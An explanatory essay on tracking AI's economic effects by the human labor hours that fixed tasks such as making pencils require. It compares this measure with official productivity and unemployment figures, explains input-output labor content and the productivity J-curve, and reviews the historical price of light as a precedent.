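# Tracking AI's economic impact by the labor hours that fixed tasks take

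## What does it mean to track AI by the hours a fixed task takes?

Economists usually track a new technology's effect with economy-wide figures, such as output per hour of work or the unemployment rate. Another way is to pick particular goods and services, keep each one the same from year to year, and record how many hours of human work one unit takes. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over part of the work, the hours fall, whether or not anyone loses a job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made similar counts during the Second World War, when it studied the labor that defense industries such as synthetic rubber and shipbuilding required. Economists have also calculated how long people in different centuries had to work to buy the same amount of light.

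The proposal to track AI this way came up in a discussion of an essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky (2021) asked how anyone would know we were approaching transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different from the present. Someone forecasting world population can count people and extend the line, but Karnofsky saw no comparable quantity for AI. He thought plotting how impressive AI systems are would be unreliable, partly because abilities arrive in an odd order (programs played superhuman chess long before any could reliably tell cats from dogs) and partly because researchers disagree about whether a given result matters. He advised looking for underlying factors that change regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models.

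On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader opened a thread under the essay by asking what a plausible capabilities timeline would look like. The reader argued that AI takes over part of a job at a time, cheaply and fast, and companies then reorganize around it, so the order in which jobs disappear will be strange and sometimes ill-defined. The reader suggested listing capabilities and ticking them off instead. Someone replied that even partial job displacement is worth tracking, because it requires only that machines reduce the need for human labor, however they do the work. The next commenter worried that coarse figures such as unemployment, or the average productivity of labor against capital, could miss AI progress if AI makes workers more productive. This commenter suggested asking each year how many hours of human labor it took to make a pencil, but added that software is too varied for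 this to be easy.

The comment is a few sentences long and leaves most of the work undone, but it answers part of Karnofsky's complaint, because hours are a unit that nobody disputes. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and the choice matters a good deal. Karnofsky was mainly interested in AI that could automate scientific and technological research, and the labor needed to make a pencil could fall to zero without being much evidence of that. Pencil making may also be slow to show AI's effects. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) found that progress on the fine motor skills robots need in production had lagged well behind generative AI, which produces text, code and images. The change would then appear later in factories than in offices. The pencil is best used as a simple case for getting the definitions right.

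### Tasks and fixed tasks

Labor economists often use "task" for one of the activities that make up a job. A secretary's tasks, for example, include typing letters and keeping a diary. Bessen (2020) treats the distinction between tasks and jobs as central to the study of automation, because a given technology tends to automate a particular task and only rarely eliminates a whole job. Tasks are useful for counting hours when they end in a result someone can count, such as a packed box of pencils or a translated contract.

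A *fixed task* is a good or service specified closely enough that researchers can measure the same thing in different years. For a pencil, the specification might call for a cedar body, an HB core, a painted surface and an eraser, with a permitted rate of defects. It must also define which work counts, such as whether the task begins with a tree or with sawn slats arriving at the factory. Two records that count different work can show different trends even if both describe the product perfectly.

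*Task hours* are the hours of human work spent directly on one completed fixed task, including supervision, checking and repair. Leaving out the last three would understate the hours needed when a machine works fast but makes mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies a similar rule to office work. It uses GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, with five assignments per occupation, and compares the recorded times of experts who worked with and without AI. The time without AI covers setup, reading the source material, doing the work and checking it. The time with AI covers setup, prompting, waiting for the system's output, monitoring, review and correction. Counting the wait is reasonable when the expert sits and watches, but it would overstate the hours in an office where people turn to something else in the meantime.

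### The pencil in three quantities

Suppose a factory makes 10 million pencils a year and its staff work 40,000 hours. With H for hours and Q for the number of finished pencils, task hours are H/Q, which comes to 4 hours per thousand pencils, or about 14 seconds each. (All the pencil figures here are invented.)

Those 4 hours don't include work done outside the factory. *Total labor content* is task hours plus the hours needed to produce the materials, tools, energy and services that the factory buys. Suppose that, for a thousand pencils, felling and hauling the logs takes 1 hour and cutting them into slats at a sawmill takes 2. Graphite powder, paint, erasers, electricity and the wear on the machines account for another 3 hours. Adding these 6 hours to the factory's 4 gives a total labor content of 10 hours.

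Following suppliers by hand soon becomes hopeless, because the sawmill uses electricity, the power company uses steel, and the steelworks uses electricity again. An input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other, makes the sum manageable. Let A be the matrix that lists how much of each product goes into one unit of every other product, and let l be the row of direct hours per unit. Direct labor is l, suppliers' labor is lA, the labor of the suppliers' suppliers is lA², and so on. As long as each round is smaller than the last by enough, the endless series adds up to

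v = l + lA + lA² + … = l(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and v gives the total hours per unit of each product. The inverse matrix carries the name of the economist Wassily Leontief. *Productivity propagation with networks transformation* (2019) uses the same calculation, labor coefficients times the Leontief inverse, to estimate how much labor an economy would need after a change in productivity.

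The third quantity, *time price*, is the price of a good divided by an hourly wage, p/w, which is how long someone must work to buy it. If a thousand pencils cost $400 and everyone earns $25 an hour, the time price is 16 hours. That is 6 hours more than the total labor content of 10 hours, because wages along the whole supply chain account for only $250 of the price. The other $150 covers profit, interest, rent and taxes.

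The three quantities can move separately. Each of the last three rows below changes one thing about the starting year.

| Per thousand pencils | Task hours | Total labor content | Time price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting year | 4.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 hours |
| Factory buys in its graphite cores | 2.5 | 10.0 | 16.0 hours |
| All wages rise by 10 percent | 4.0 | 10.0 | 15.5 hours |
| An AI camera system takes over inspection | 3.5 | 9.6 | 16.0 hours |

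In the second row, the factory stops making its own cores, which took its staff 1.5 hours per thousand pencils, and buys them from a firm whose workers take just as long. Task hours at the factory drop by more than a third, so an observer who looked only there would see a large improvement, even though each pencil takes as much labor as before. Anyone tracking task hours can avoid this error by counting the same steps every time, including core-making, wherever they happen. Total labor content doesn't need this correction because it already includes the supplier's hours.

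After the wage rise, every worker and machine does the same work as before. Wages now come to $275 per thousand pencils, and if the other $150 stays the same, the price rises to $425. Dividing that by the new wage of $27.50 gives a time price of about 15.5 hours. The time price would fall further if the factory were slow to raise its price, and it wouldn't fall at all if profits, rents and taxes also rose by 10 percent. So a falling time price is good news for people who buy pencils, but on its own it is weak evidence about how people make them.

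Only the last row describes a change in technology. The camera system saves half an hour of checking but adds a tenth of an hour of work at the suppliers that make and maintain it. The time price does not change, because the factory has kept its price at $400 and taken the saving as profit. In a competitive trade, the price would probably fall eventually.

Between task hours and total labor content, the second is the sounder guide to whether a product needs less human work, and it is much harder to get. The gap between them can be large. The Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries* puts oil and gas extraction at 0.72 direct jobs and 2.72 supplier jobs per million dollars. For crop production the figures are 6.96 and 5.18. Direct labor is thus about a fifth of the combined count in the first industry and more than half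 in the second. (The institute also lists the jobs that workers' own spending supports. Those have no place in labor content, since nobody needs them to make the product.)

These tables fall short of what the pencil example requires. They count jobs, which vary in hours, per million dollars, so a rise in the price of pencils would lower the ratio even if the work stayed the same. They also cover whole industries, which group pencils with other goods. BLS's *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* has the same form, with historical tables of the employment that a million dollars of each industry's production generates directly and indirectly. BLS took the tables down in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, and promised updated ones with its next employment projections.

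AI makes suppliers' hours even harder to count. A firm that replaces some of its clerks' work with a subscription is buying an input from a supplier, as the pencil factory did with its cores. Some hours have moved to the AI developer, the data center and the chip plant. Unlike the core-maker's hours, most of these serve many customers at once, so someone has to decide how much of the labor of building a model to assign to each invoice it helps process.

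### What capability tests and job counts measure

A capability test gives an AI system a problem and grades the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best model scored 13.4 percent when the test came out, and Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is real progress, but it can't be converted into hours saved. Some tests relate more closely to hours. The research group METR, for example, measures its tasks by how long they take people, from a few seconds to many hours, but the results still describe what a system can complete rather than how much labor it saves.

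For each assignment, *Joules-to-GDP* records the experts' hours and the AI system's completion time, which is the time until a run stops, including failed runs. Completion time isn't human work, so it doesn't count toward task hours. A system might finish a report in ten minutes and leave an expert with three hours of checking, or with none, and only the expert's time counts. Expert time measured in a study shows what a person can save under the study's conditions. To find out what happened to the task in the economy, someone has to return to the firms that do it and count the hours their workers spend on it.

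Firms may have changed very little. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* points out that AI has passed the bar exam without displacing lawyers, and that much of a job consists of ambiguous instructions and changing circumstances that an exam leaves out. A record of task hours would measure how long a law office spent this year on a fixed task, such as a standard residential lease, rather than exam performance or the state of the profession as a whole.

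A job count measures employment, which can stay the same while the hours a task takes fall sharply. Total hours in pencil-making are the hours per pencil times the number of pencils. If the factory goes from 4 hours per thousand pencils to 2, and customers respond by buying 20 million pencils instead of 10 million, the staff still work 40,000 hours. Demand for pencils is unlikely to double, but demand for software or legal advice might if they became cheaper.

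New products can have the same effect across an economy. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) simulates an AI advance that makes computing 50 percent more efficient and cuts the effort founders need to start a project by 25 percent. Its model separates hired hours on existing products from hired hours on products that come later. Total hours change little in every version of the model, despite the large technical change. In the main case, hired hours fall by 0.07 percent at first and return to their old path after about four years. Hours on existing and later products together show a gain of 0.27 percent. Under other assumptions about how people's working time responds to income, hours are 2.31 percent higher or 0.57 percent lower after fifteen years.

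The two official figures that the pencil comment distrusted have standard definitions. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force, meaning people who have a job or are actively looking for one, that has no job. Aggregate productivity is an economy's or sector's inflation-adjusted output per hour worked; BLS calculates it as real output divided by total hours. (Total factor productivity, a related figure, divides output by labor and capital combined.)

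For a factory that makes only one kind of pencil, output per hour is the inverse of task hours. If a thousand pencils take 4 hours, the factory makes 250 an hour, and halving the task hours doubles that rate. An economy also makes haircuts and jet engines, so BLS has to weight quantities by prices to add them together. The sum covers far more than any list of fixed tasks could, but a large change in one kind of work can be hard to find in it. In 2025 the National Academies judged that AI had raised productivity substantially on certain tasks but hardly at all in the aggregate, and attributed this to low adoption. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds a second possible explanation, that part of the gain is in quality and convenience, which the statistics have trouble recording.

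## Why might productivity and unemployment figures miss what AI does?

The latest American figures look unremarkable. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March, the bureau had estimated average growth at 2.2 percent a year over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. About half of that cycle came before the release of ChatGPT, so the past year's growth is close to an average that includes several years with almost no generative AI at work.

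Businesses have meanwhile bought much more AI. Among customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, the share paying for AI tools rose from 26 percent in January 2025 to 48 percent in February 2026. Ramp's customers aren't typical of American firms, as Goldschlag warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 report for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington. But the upward trend is clear enough. Either AI has changed work substantially and the statistics fail to show it, or it hasn't yet changed much outside a few occupations. Deciding between the two requires some knowledge of how agencies produce the figures.

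### From spending to output per hour

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, adds up spending on finished goods and services by households, businesses and governments, then adds exports and subtracts imports. To turn spending into a quantity, it divides spending on each kind of product by a *deflator*, a price index for that product. If spending on pencils rises 5 percent and pencil prices rise 3 percent, the accounts show about 2 percent more pencils. The agency then combines the quantities, weighting each by its share of spending.

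BLS takes this total and removes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and private households. What remains is the output of the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy. Dividing by hours worked, which BLS gets mainly from a survey of employers, gives the headline productivity figure. For growth rates, this comes to roughly

productivity growth = spending growth − price growth − hours growth

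The first two terms on the right give the growth of real output. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 5.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and hours grew at 0.5 percent, so productivity grew at 4.9 percent.

If the price index rises 3 percent when a correct one would rise 2, measured productivity growth comes out about one percentage point too low. But if statisticians understated growth by half a percentage point in 2015 and still do today, their figures would still show an acceleration. The error can mask AI's effect only if it has grown since AI arrived, and critics of the statistics don't always show that it has.

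### Who counts as unemployed

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of households. Anyone who did paid work in the survey week, even for an hour, counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person without work must generally be available for a job and have looked for one in the past four weeks, though people waiting to be recalled from a layoff don't need to have looked. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including a graduate who gave up applying two months ago. The number of jobs comes from a separate survey of employers, so the two sets of results in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) can disagree.

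In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point. Rainey attributes the fall to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000. That explanation fits the numbers, since the rate drops by a tenth of a point if 178,000 unemployed people in a labor force of about 171 million stop looking for work, even if nobody finds a job.

Berger (2026) is less worried in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. He thinks the labor force is growing so slowly that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are enough to lower unemployment, and he attributes the rest to ordinary monthly noise. He also disputes the widely repeated claim that the labor force lost a million people in a year. BLS adopts new population estimates each January without revising the earlier months, so comparing November with the previous November mixes a change in the estimates with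 a change in the number of workers. An experimental BLS series that corrects for this shows that the labor force grew by 337,000.

Neither explanation involves AI, and AI could be saving a lot of labor without affecting the unemployment rate. Suppose it halves the time an insurer's 100 clerks need to handle claims. The insurer moves 20 of the 50 surplus clerks to disputes it used to neglect, another 20 find jobs elsewhere, and 10 retire. Unemployment ends up where it began, although each claim takes half as much work. Fewer clerks would have to leave claims work if demand for insurance grew, as it did for the pencil factory that doubled its sales.

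A standard formula shows what the rate does respond to. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, and nobody enters or leaves the labor force, unemployment settles at

u = s / (s + f)

If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate is about 3.8 percent. If AI permanently raised monthly job losses by a tenth, the rate would rise to about 4.2 percent. Many more people would lose their jobs, but a change in immigration policy or interest rates could easily mask a difference of 0.4 points. If AI mainly led firms to hire fewer beginners, it would affect the share of unemployed people who find work each month, or the number of people who look for it.

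Building AI also creates jobs. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and construction firms added 8,000. A data center can lower unemployment while people are building it and raise unemployment once its computers start doing office work, but the unemployment rate shows only the net result.

### Output without a good price

The most obvious problem is with deflators, the price indexes used to adjust output for inflation. Statisticians should count improvements in a product as more output, and they do this reasonably well for cars, whose features they can list and compare. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that AI services change quickly, in ways that are hard to list, and often improve without any change in price. If a subscription costs the same this year and does twice as much, an ordinary price index shows no change and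 the accounts show no extra output. The same problem affects organizations that use AI. A hospital that uses AI to make more accurate diagnoses on the same budget will appear to produce no more than before if its output is calculated from its costs or revenue.

Adjusting for quality could greatly change estimates of AI's growth. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put spending on AI computing power at about $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). That is under 1 percent of a roughly $30 trillion economy, which partly explains why AI is hard to see in the overall figures. But chips have become more efficient, so each dollar buys more computing. Korinek and McKelvey estimate, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, that the AI economy grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality. This 27-fold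 increase is hard to interpret, because people did not get 27 times as much useful work out of AI in a year, and a fair amount of the extra computing may have gone into longer answers to the same questions. The estimate is better evidence that the choice of deflator matters than of how much AI added to the economy.

A very valuable product can also add little to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, if it is cheap. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* imagines a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health and costs almost nothing to make. Because people would spend so little on it, it would barely appear in GDP. The article is right that the drug would eventually have little weight, but it somewhat understates what the statistics would capture. If the drug started out expensive and became cheap, real output would rise as the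 price fell, while people were still spending a lot on it. GDP would miss most of the benefit if the drug were nearly free from the first day, as some AI services are.

Public services often have no price, so statisticians value many of them by what they cost to run. If 100 clerks in a benefits office, each costing $60,000 a year, process 50,000 claims, the office's output is valued at $6 million. If AI then allows 80 clerks to process the same number of claims, recorded output falls to $4.8 million and output per clerk stays at $60,000, although the time per claim has fallen from 4 hours to 3.2. The headline American productivity figure avoids this error by leaving government out, so even an improvement in every benefits office in the country wouldn't affect it. Some agencies do count public output directly, but Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to improve the effectiveness of services more than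 their volume, and a count of lessons taught, for example, doesn't measure how much pupils learned.

Household consumption in the national accounts also leaves out the AI services that people use for free. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures showing that in early 2025 OpenAI had about 400 million weekly users and 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. Economists have suggested accounting for free services by adding the cost of providing them, applying the price of the paid version, or running experiments to find out how much money people would want in exchange for giving them up.

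Productivity figures can still reflect gains from free AI tools used at work. If a bookkeeper finishes the accounts in half the time with a free chatbot, the firm needs fewer hours for the same output, so output per hour rises whether or not anyone recorded the chatbot. The same is true of tools that a firm builds for its own staff. However, the figures don't show that the gains came from AI. Official surveys tend to group AI purchases with other software and to record whether a firm uses AI, but not how much.

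Free use of AI at home can lower recorded output. A couple who would have paid a lawyer $1,500 for a simple will might write it with a chatbot instead. They still get a will, but GDP is $1,500 smaller. Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change, and Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI could slow both GDP and measured productivity in this way. The argument is stronger for GDP than for productivity, because the lawyer's hours disappear along with the fee, so output per hour falls only if the lost work had above-average value per hour. Measuring task hours is also difficult here, because someone has to decide whether the evening the couple spends writing the will counts as labor.

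### The J-curve

Firms can't get much out of a new technology until they have reorganized around it. Staff have to clean up data, rewrite procedures and train their colleagues. This work is an investment, since it takes staff time now and raises output later, but national accounts don't record most of it as one. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this omission could make measured productivity dip before it rises, a pattern they named the productivity J-curve.

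For example, in a hypothetical firm of 100 people, ten stop serving customers in the middle year and spend their time reorganizing.

| Year | Serving customers | Reorganizing | Sales | Recorded output per worker | With the reorganizing counted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| During | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| After | 100 | 0 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $115,000 |

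Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 28 percent. The firm actually spent a million dollars' worth of work on itself and became 15 percent more productive, which neither number shows well. If many firms in an economy were in the middle row, official figures would understate productivity and later overstate its growth.

Some evidence suggests that this has happened with AI. Goldschlag cites a study of American manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, which found that AI first reduced labor productivity and later improved it. The study used the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, whose most recent AI questions covered 2020 to 2022, so it concerns machine vision and similar systems more than the language models that offices now use.

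The J-curve explains weak figures a little too easily, because a firm in the middle row looks just like a firm that has wasted its money. Telling them apart would require measuring the reorganizing itself, for instance by counting the hours staff spend on training and new procedures. A record of task hours wouldn't automatically include those hours. The ten people in the example complete no tasks for customers, so an observer who timed only finished work would see neither a decline nor a cost in the middle year.

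### Late figures and uncertain causes

Monthly and quarterly figures come out fairly quickly and are later revised. BLS first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent and then cut it to 0.3 percent, according to Quartz's *US worker productivity first quarter 2026 revised lower* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter. A jump like that reflects noise in quarterly data more than it reflects technology. Job counts are revised too. In the table in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), a gain of 60,000 jobs for September 2026 became a gain of 3,000.

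Revisions to hours matter as much as revisions to output. In March 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 from 4.9 percent to 5.2 percent. Together with a strong fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth over the business cycle from 2.0 percent a year to 2.2 percent. An AI contribution of 0.2 points a year would be about the same size as that change.

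Official figures can arrive late or not at all. The government shutdown in late 2025 delayed third-quarter productivity figures by two months, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. There is no unemployment rate for October 2025 because BLS couldn't go back and collect the data, according to National Mortgage News' *US payrolls rise 64,000 after October drop, unemployment up*. Data from surveys about AI can take even longer. Goldschlag found that answers to the Annual Business Survey are two years old when the Census Bureau publishes them.

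For forecasting, a late measure could be worse than an inaccurate one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the point of no return with advanced AI might come years before world output starts to accelerate. If so, even a perfectly accurate GDP figure would arrive too late. Task hours would have the same problem, since they also depend on the AI that firms already use.

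Even if productivity sped up or unemployment rose, economists would still have to work out whether AI was the reason. The studies of young workers that Goldschlag collects show how difficult this is. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll data a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Two other teams found that jobs in exposed occupations began to decline before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A fourth study found that work-from-home policies predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did. All four studies could have the right numbers, since AI-exposed jobs are often ones people can do from home.

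Asking firms directly about AI's effects works for a while, but Goldschlag expects the answers to get worse as firms make other changes at the same time and lose track of what caused what. Total factor productivity, which Coyle and Poquiz discuss, is also hard to interpret because it is the growth that remains after economists account for labor and capital. When the airline Qantas used AI to plan routes and save fuel, the gain went into that remainder along with every other improvement in the economy.

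### What the critics would measure instead

Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with the steam engine. If statisticians had kept input-output tables at the time, they would have seen cotton mills buying more engines and selling more cotton, but not the factory system. To see that, they would have had to count new factories and textile workers in towns. For AI, Coyle and Poquiz recommend asking workers in labor force surveys which tasks they do and how long each takes, auditing how firms organize their work, and recording the time needed per unit of output, which is very close to the pencil proposal. They also want agencies to obtain data from technology companies, which hold many of the relevant records.

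Goldschlag focuses more on making better use of existing surveys and records. His eleven recommendations include asking about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year, adding occupations to the quarterly employment data that the Census Bureau draws from unemployment insurance records, and linking firms' answers about AI to records of whom they hire and lose. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, instead of guessing AI use from occupations. Better question wording would also help. In November 2025, the Census Bureau switched from asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods and services to asking whether they used it for any business function, and the share saying yes rose from 10 percent to 17 percent. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 percent to 78 percent across sources.

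These improvements would cost less than a new program to time work, and would provide a lot of information about which firms use AI and what happens to their employees. But none of the eleven would measure how many hours a particular product takes to make.

### The case for the aggregates

Productivity and unemployment figures have faults, but they cover nearly all paid work, whereas people who draw up a list of fixed tasks may be tempted to include the ones AI is good at. Weighting tasks by spending guards against this, because even a very large saving on a small activity barely changes the total. This insensitivity may seem a defect to readers looking for early signs of AI progress, but it is correct for measuring whether the country is getting richer.

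The aggregates also include work that is newer than the task list. Few people in 2020 would have thought to time the checking of AI-written code, but the statistics included the hours and output of people doing it as soon as firms began paying for it. The advantage of aggregates is even clearer for job losses. If claims take half as long to process and the surplus clerks can't find other work, task hours capture only the time saved, while the unemployment rate includes the clerks for as long as they keep looking.

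The figures may show only a small effect because the true effect is small. Goldschlag reports a survey of about six thousand executives in four countries, in which around 90 percent said AI had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In Census Bureau data, more than 95 percent of firms saw no effect on their employment, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms that had automated tasks, 71 percent said they had automated only a small number. Workers surveyed in late 2024 reported time savings worth 1.4 percent of all working hours. If workers had used all the saved time to produce more, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4 percent in total over two years.

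Mismeasured prices can't explain these answers, because the executives were describing their own firms rather than relying on a deflator. But they may have been poorly informed about what their staff do with chatbots, and they answered in early 2026 at the latest, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. Only about 40 percent of the executives predicted no effect over the next three years.

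## What did the price of light and of computing show?

Long before AI, economists had evidence that price indexes could miss a great deal of technical progress, and some of the best comes from the history of lighting. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus estimated what people paid for light from Babylonian times to the 1990s. He later made similar estimates for arithmetic. Both studies followed a service that stays the same while the products that provide it change. This is close to tracking a fixed task, but Nordhaus measured prices rather than the hours worked by the people who made the candles or the computers.

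### Pricing light instead of lamps

People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity for light, so Nordhaus priced the light itself, in lumen-hours. A lumen measures how much visible light a source gives off, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. According to Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700*, an old-fashioned 100-watt bulb produces a thousand lumen-hours in a little under 40 minutes, while a single candle would need about 75 hours.

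The price of light depends on what energy costs and on how much light a lamp gets out of it:

price per lumen-hour = price per unit of energy / lumen-hours per unit of energy

The website Human Progress lists Nordhaus's estimates of how much light different sources gave per watt. An ordinary bulb of 1990 gave about 14 lumens per watt, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 68. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thousand lumen-hours cost 0.7 cents with the first bulb and 0.15 cents with the second. A price index that tracks electricity shows no change when a household switches from the first bulb to the second. Earlier light sources were far less efficient. An open fire gave about 0.002 lumens per watt, whale oil 0.13, and the filament bulb of 1883 gave 2.6.

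The best-known version of the series gives the hours of work needed to buy a fixed amount of light. A thousand lumen-hours took about 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours (13 minutes) in 1900, and 0.00012 hours (less than half a second) in 1992, a 45,000-fold fall from 1800.

Nordhaus compared his price of light with a traditional price index for lighting and found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth of prices by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Averaged over the period, the error is roughly 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year. Its size is uncertain, since Fouquet's *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions* cites the published version of the same study for a gap of 25- to 750-fold, depending on the method. But even a 25-fold error amounts to 1.7 percent a year, which is large next to the growth rates economists argue about.

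Indexes can go wrong in this way whenever households switch products. Suppose a statistician tracks the price of candles and then the price of kerosene, and joins the two series so that the index doesn't jump at the switch. The index records how the price of each fuel changed but leaves out the saving from switching to the better one. In lighting, much of the gain came from such switches. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that candles in the United Kingdom improved from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900, while gas lamps went from 68 to 880 between 1800 and 1950, and electric lamps then reached the thousands. Our World in Data's *From candles to electrons* reports that candles supplied more than 90 percent of British light in the early 1700s and that gas supplied 78 percent by 1850.

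An accurate record of the hours it took to make a candle would also have missed most of this, because people were giving up candles. The pencil has the same weakness, since people now do much of their writing without one. A fixed task is a better guide to progress if its specification describes what the customer gets, such as a lit room or a written page, and leaves the method open.

### Whose hours?

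The title of Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2026) accurately describes only the beginning of Nordhaus's series. His Paleolithic estimate of 58 hours measures the labor of people producing their own light, most of it spent gathering wood. The later figures are time prices, which measure how long a customer had to work to pay for the light, not how long power plant staff worked to produce it. The time price in 1992 was half a second.

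As with the pencils, higher wages alone can lower a time price. A time price still puts a rough upper limit on the labor involved, because the price has to cover the wages of everyone along the supply chain. If those people earned the average wage, the energy for a thousand lumen-hours in 1992 took at most about half a second of work. In 1800 it must have taken far more, because people had to raise animals for their fat and make the candles. Labor content therefore certainly fell by a very large factor, but that factor can't be calculated from the series.

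Taxes also affect prices without changing how long work takes. Britain taxed candles in the early eighteenth century to help pay for the War of the Spanish Succession. The tax added about 10 percent to the price of light, according to Fouquet and Pearson (2005), *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*. Making a candle presumably took as long as before.

### Two centuries of light in Britain

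Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson compiled a more detailed history for the United Kingdom, which also covered how much light people used. In *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), they found that light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800. The average person used 6,500 times as much light, while GDP per head was 15 times higher. Their earlier paper gives a breakdown in inflation-adjusted 2000 prices.

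| Year | Energy for lighting (pence per kilowatt-hour) | Lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour | Price of a million lumen-hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1700 | 38 | 27 | £13,050 |
| 1800 | 25 | 36 | £6,630 |
| 1850 | 20 | 190 | £1,175 |
| 1900 | 6 | 500 | £276 |
| 1950 | 10 | 11,600 | £10 |
| 2000 | 4 | 25,000 | £1.70 |

The figures are averages over several fuels and lamps, so dividing the energy price by the efficiency only roughly matches the last column, and the match is poor for 1900. From 1800 to 2000, energy for lighting became about 6 times cheaper and lamps became about 700 times more efficient. Between 1900 and 1950, the price of energy for lighting rose by two thirds because homes were moving to electricity, which was expensive at first. Light became 96 percent cheaper over the same period, so a price index based on energy would have wrongly shown a rise.

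These figures also give a rough estimate of how much rising wages contributed to the fall in light's time price. The inflation-adjusted price of light fell about 3,900-fold between 1800 and 2000. If wages rose 15-fold, in line with GDP per head, the time price fell about 58,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, higher wages account for roughly a quarter of that fall and cheaper light for the rest.

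People used much more light as it became cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson later estimated that the response was strongest in the late nineteenth century, when a 1 percent fall in price raised use by as much as 1.7 percent and so increased total spending on light. The response weakened rapidly in the twentieth century. Employment in a trade can therefore grow for decades while the labor needed for each unit falls, and then shrink once customers have about as much as they want.

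Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) updates the series to 2023, combining the 2006 data with figures from Fouquet's *A historical perspective on energy innovation* (2026). A million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the early fourteenth century and £2.15 in 2023, again in prices of the year 2000, a 16,000-fold decline. In the older tables, the price in 1300 was £19,875. Our World in Data adjusts for inflation with long-run price data from the Bank of England and uses five-year averages, which may explain part of the difference. Fouquet and Pearson warn that the early data often come from the records of one or a few institutions in the south of England, and they advise readers to look at orders of magnitude.

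The most recent price, £2.15, is slightly higher than the £1.70 that the older tables give for 2000. The two series adjust for inflation differently, so comparing them is risky, but light evidently hasn't become dramatically cheaper since 2000, even though LED lamps produce 66,000 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour by Fouquet's figures. This is likely because British electricity is expensive. A count of the labor hours needed to supply the light would not have risen just because gas became scarce.

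### What a lumen leaves out

Lumens measure how much visible light a lamp gives, but not its color, flicker, smoke or fire risk. Electric light is better than candlelight in most of these respects, so the fall in the price per lumen-hour probably understates the improvement. It can overstate the improvement for occasions when people prefer candlelight, such as dinner.

A similar measure for heating got worse over two centuries. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that British homes turned 13.5 percent of the energy in their fuel into useful heat in 1500 and only 11.2 percent in 1700. In between, households had replaced open hearths with fireplaces and chimneys, which wasted more heat. But chimneys also took the smoke out of the room, made it possible to burn cheap coal indoors, and were fashionable. Few people would have gone back to the hearth, but a measure of heat per unit of fuel leaves out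 these benefits and shows only the decline.

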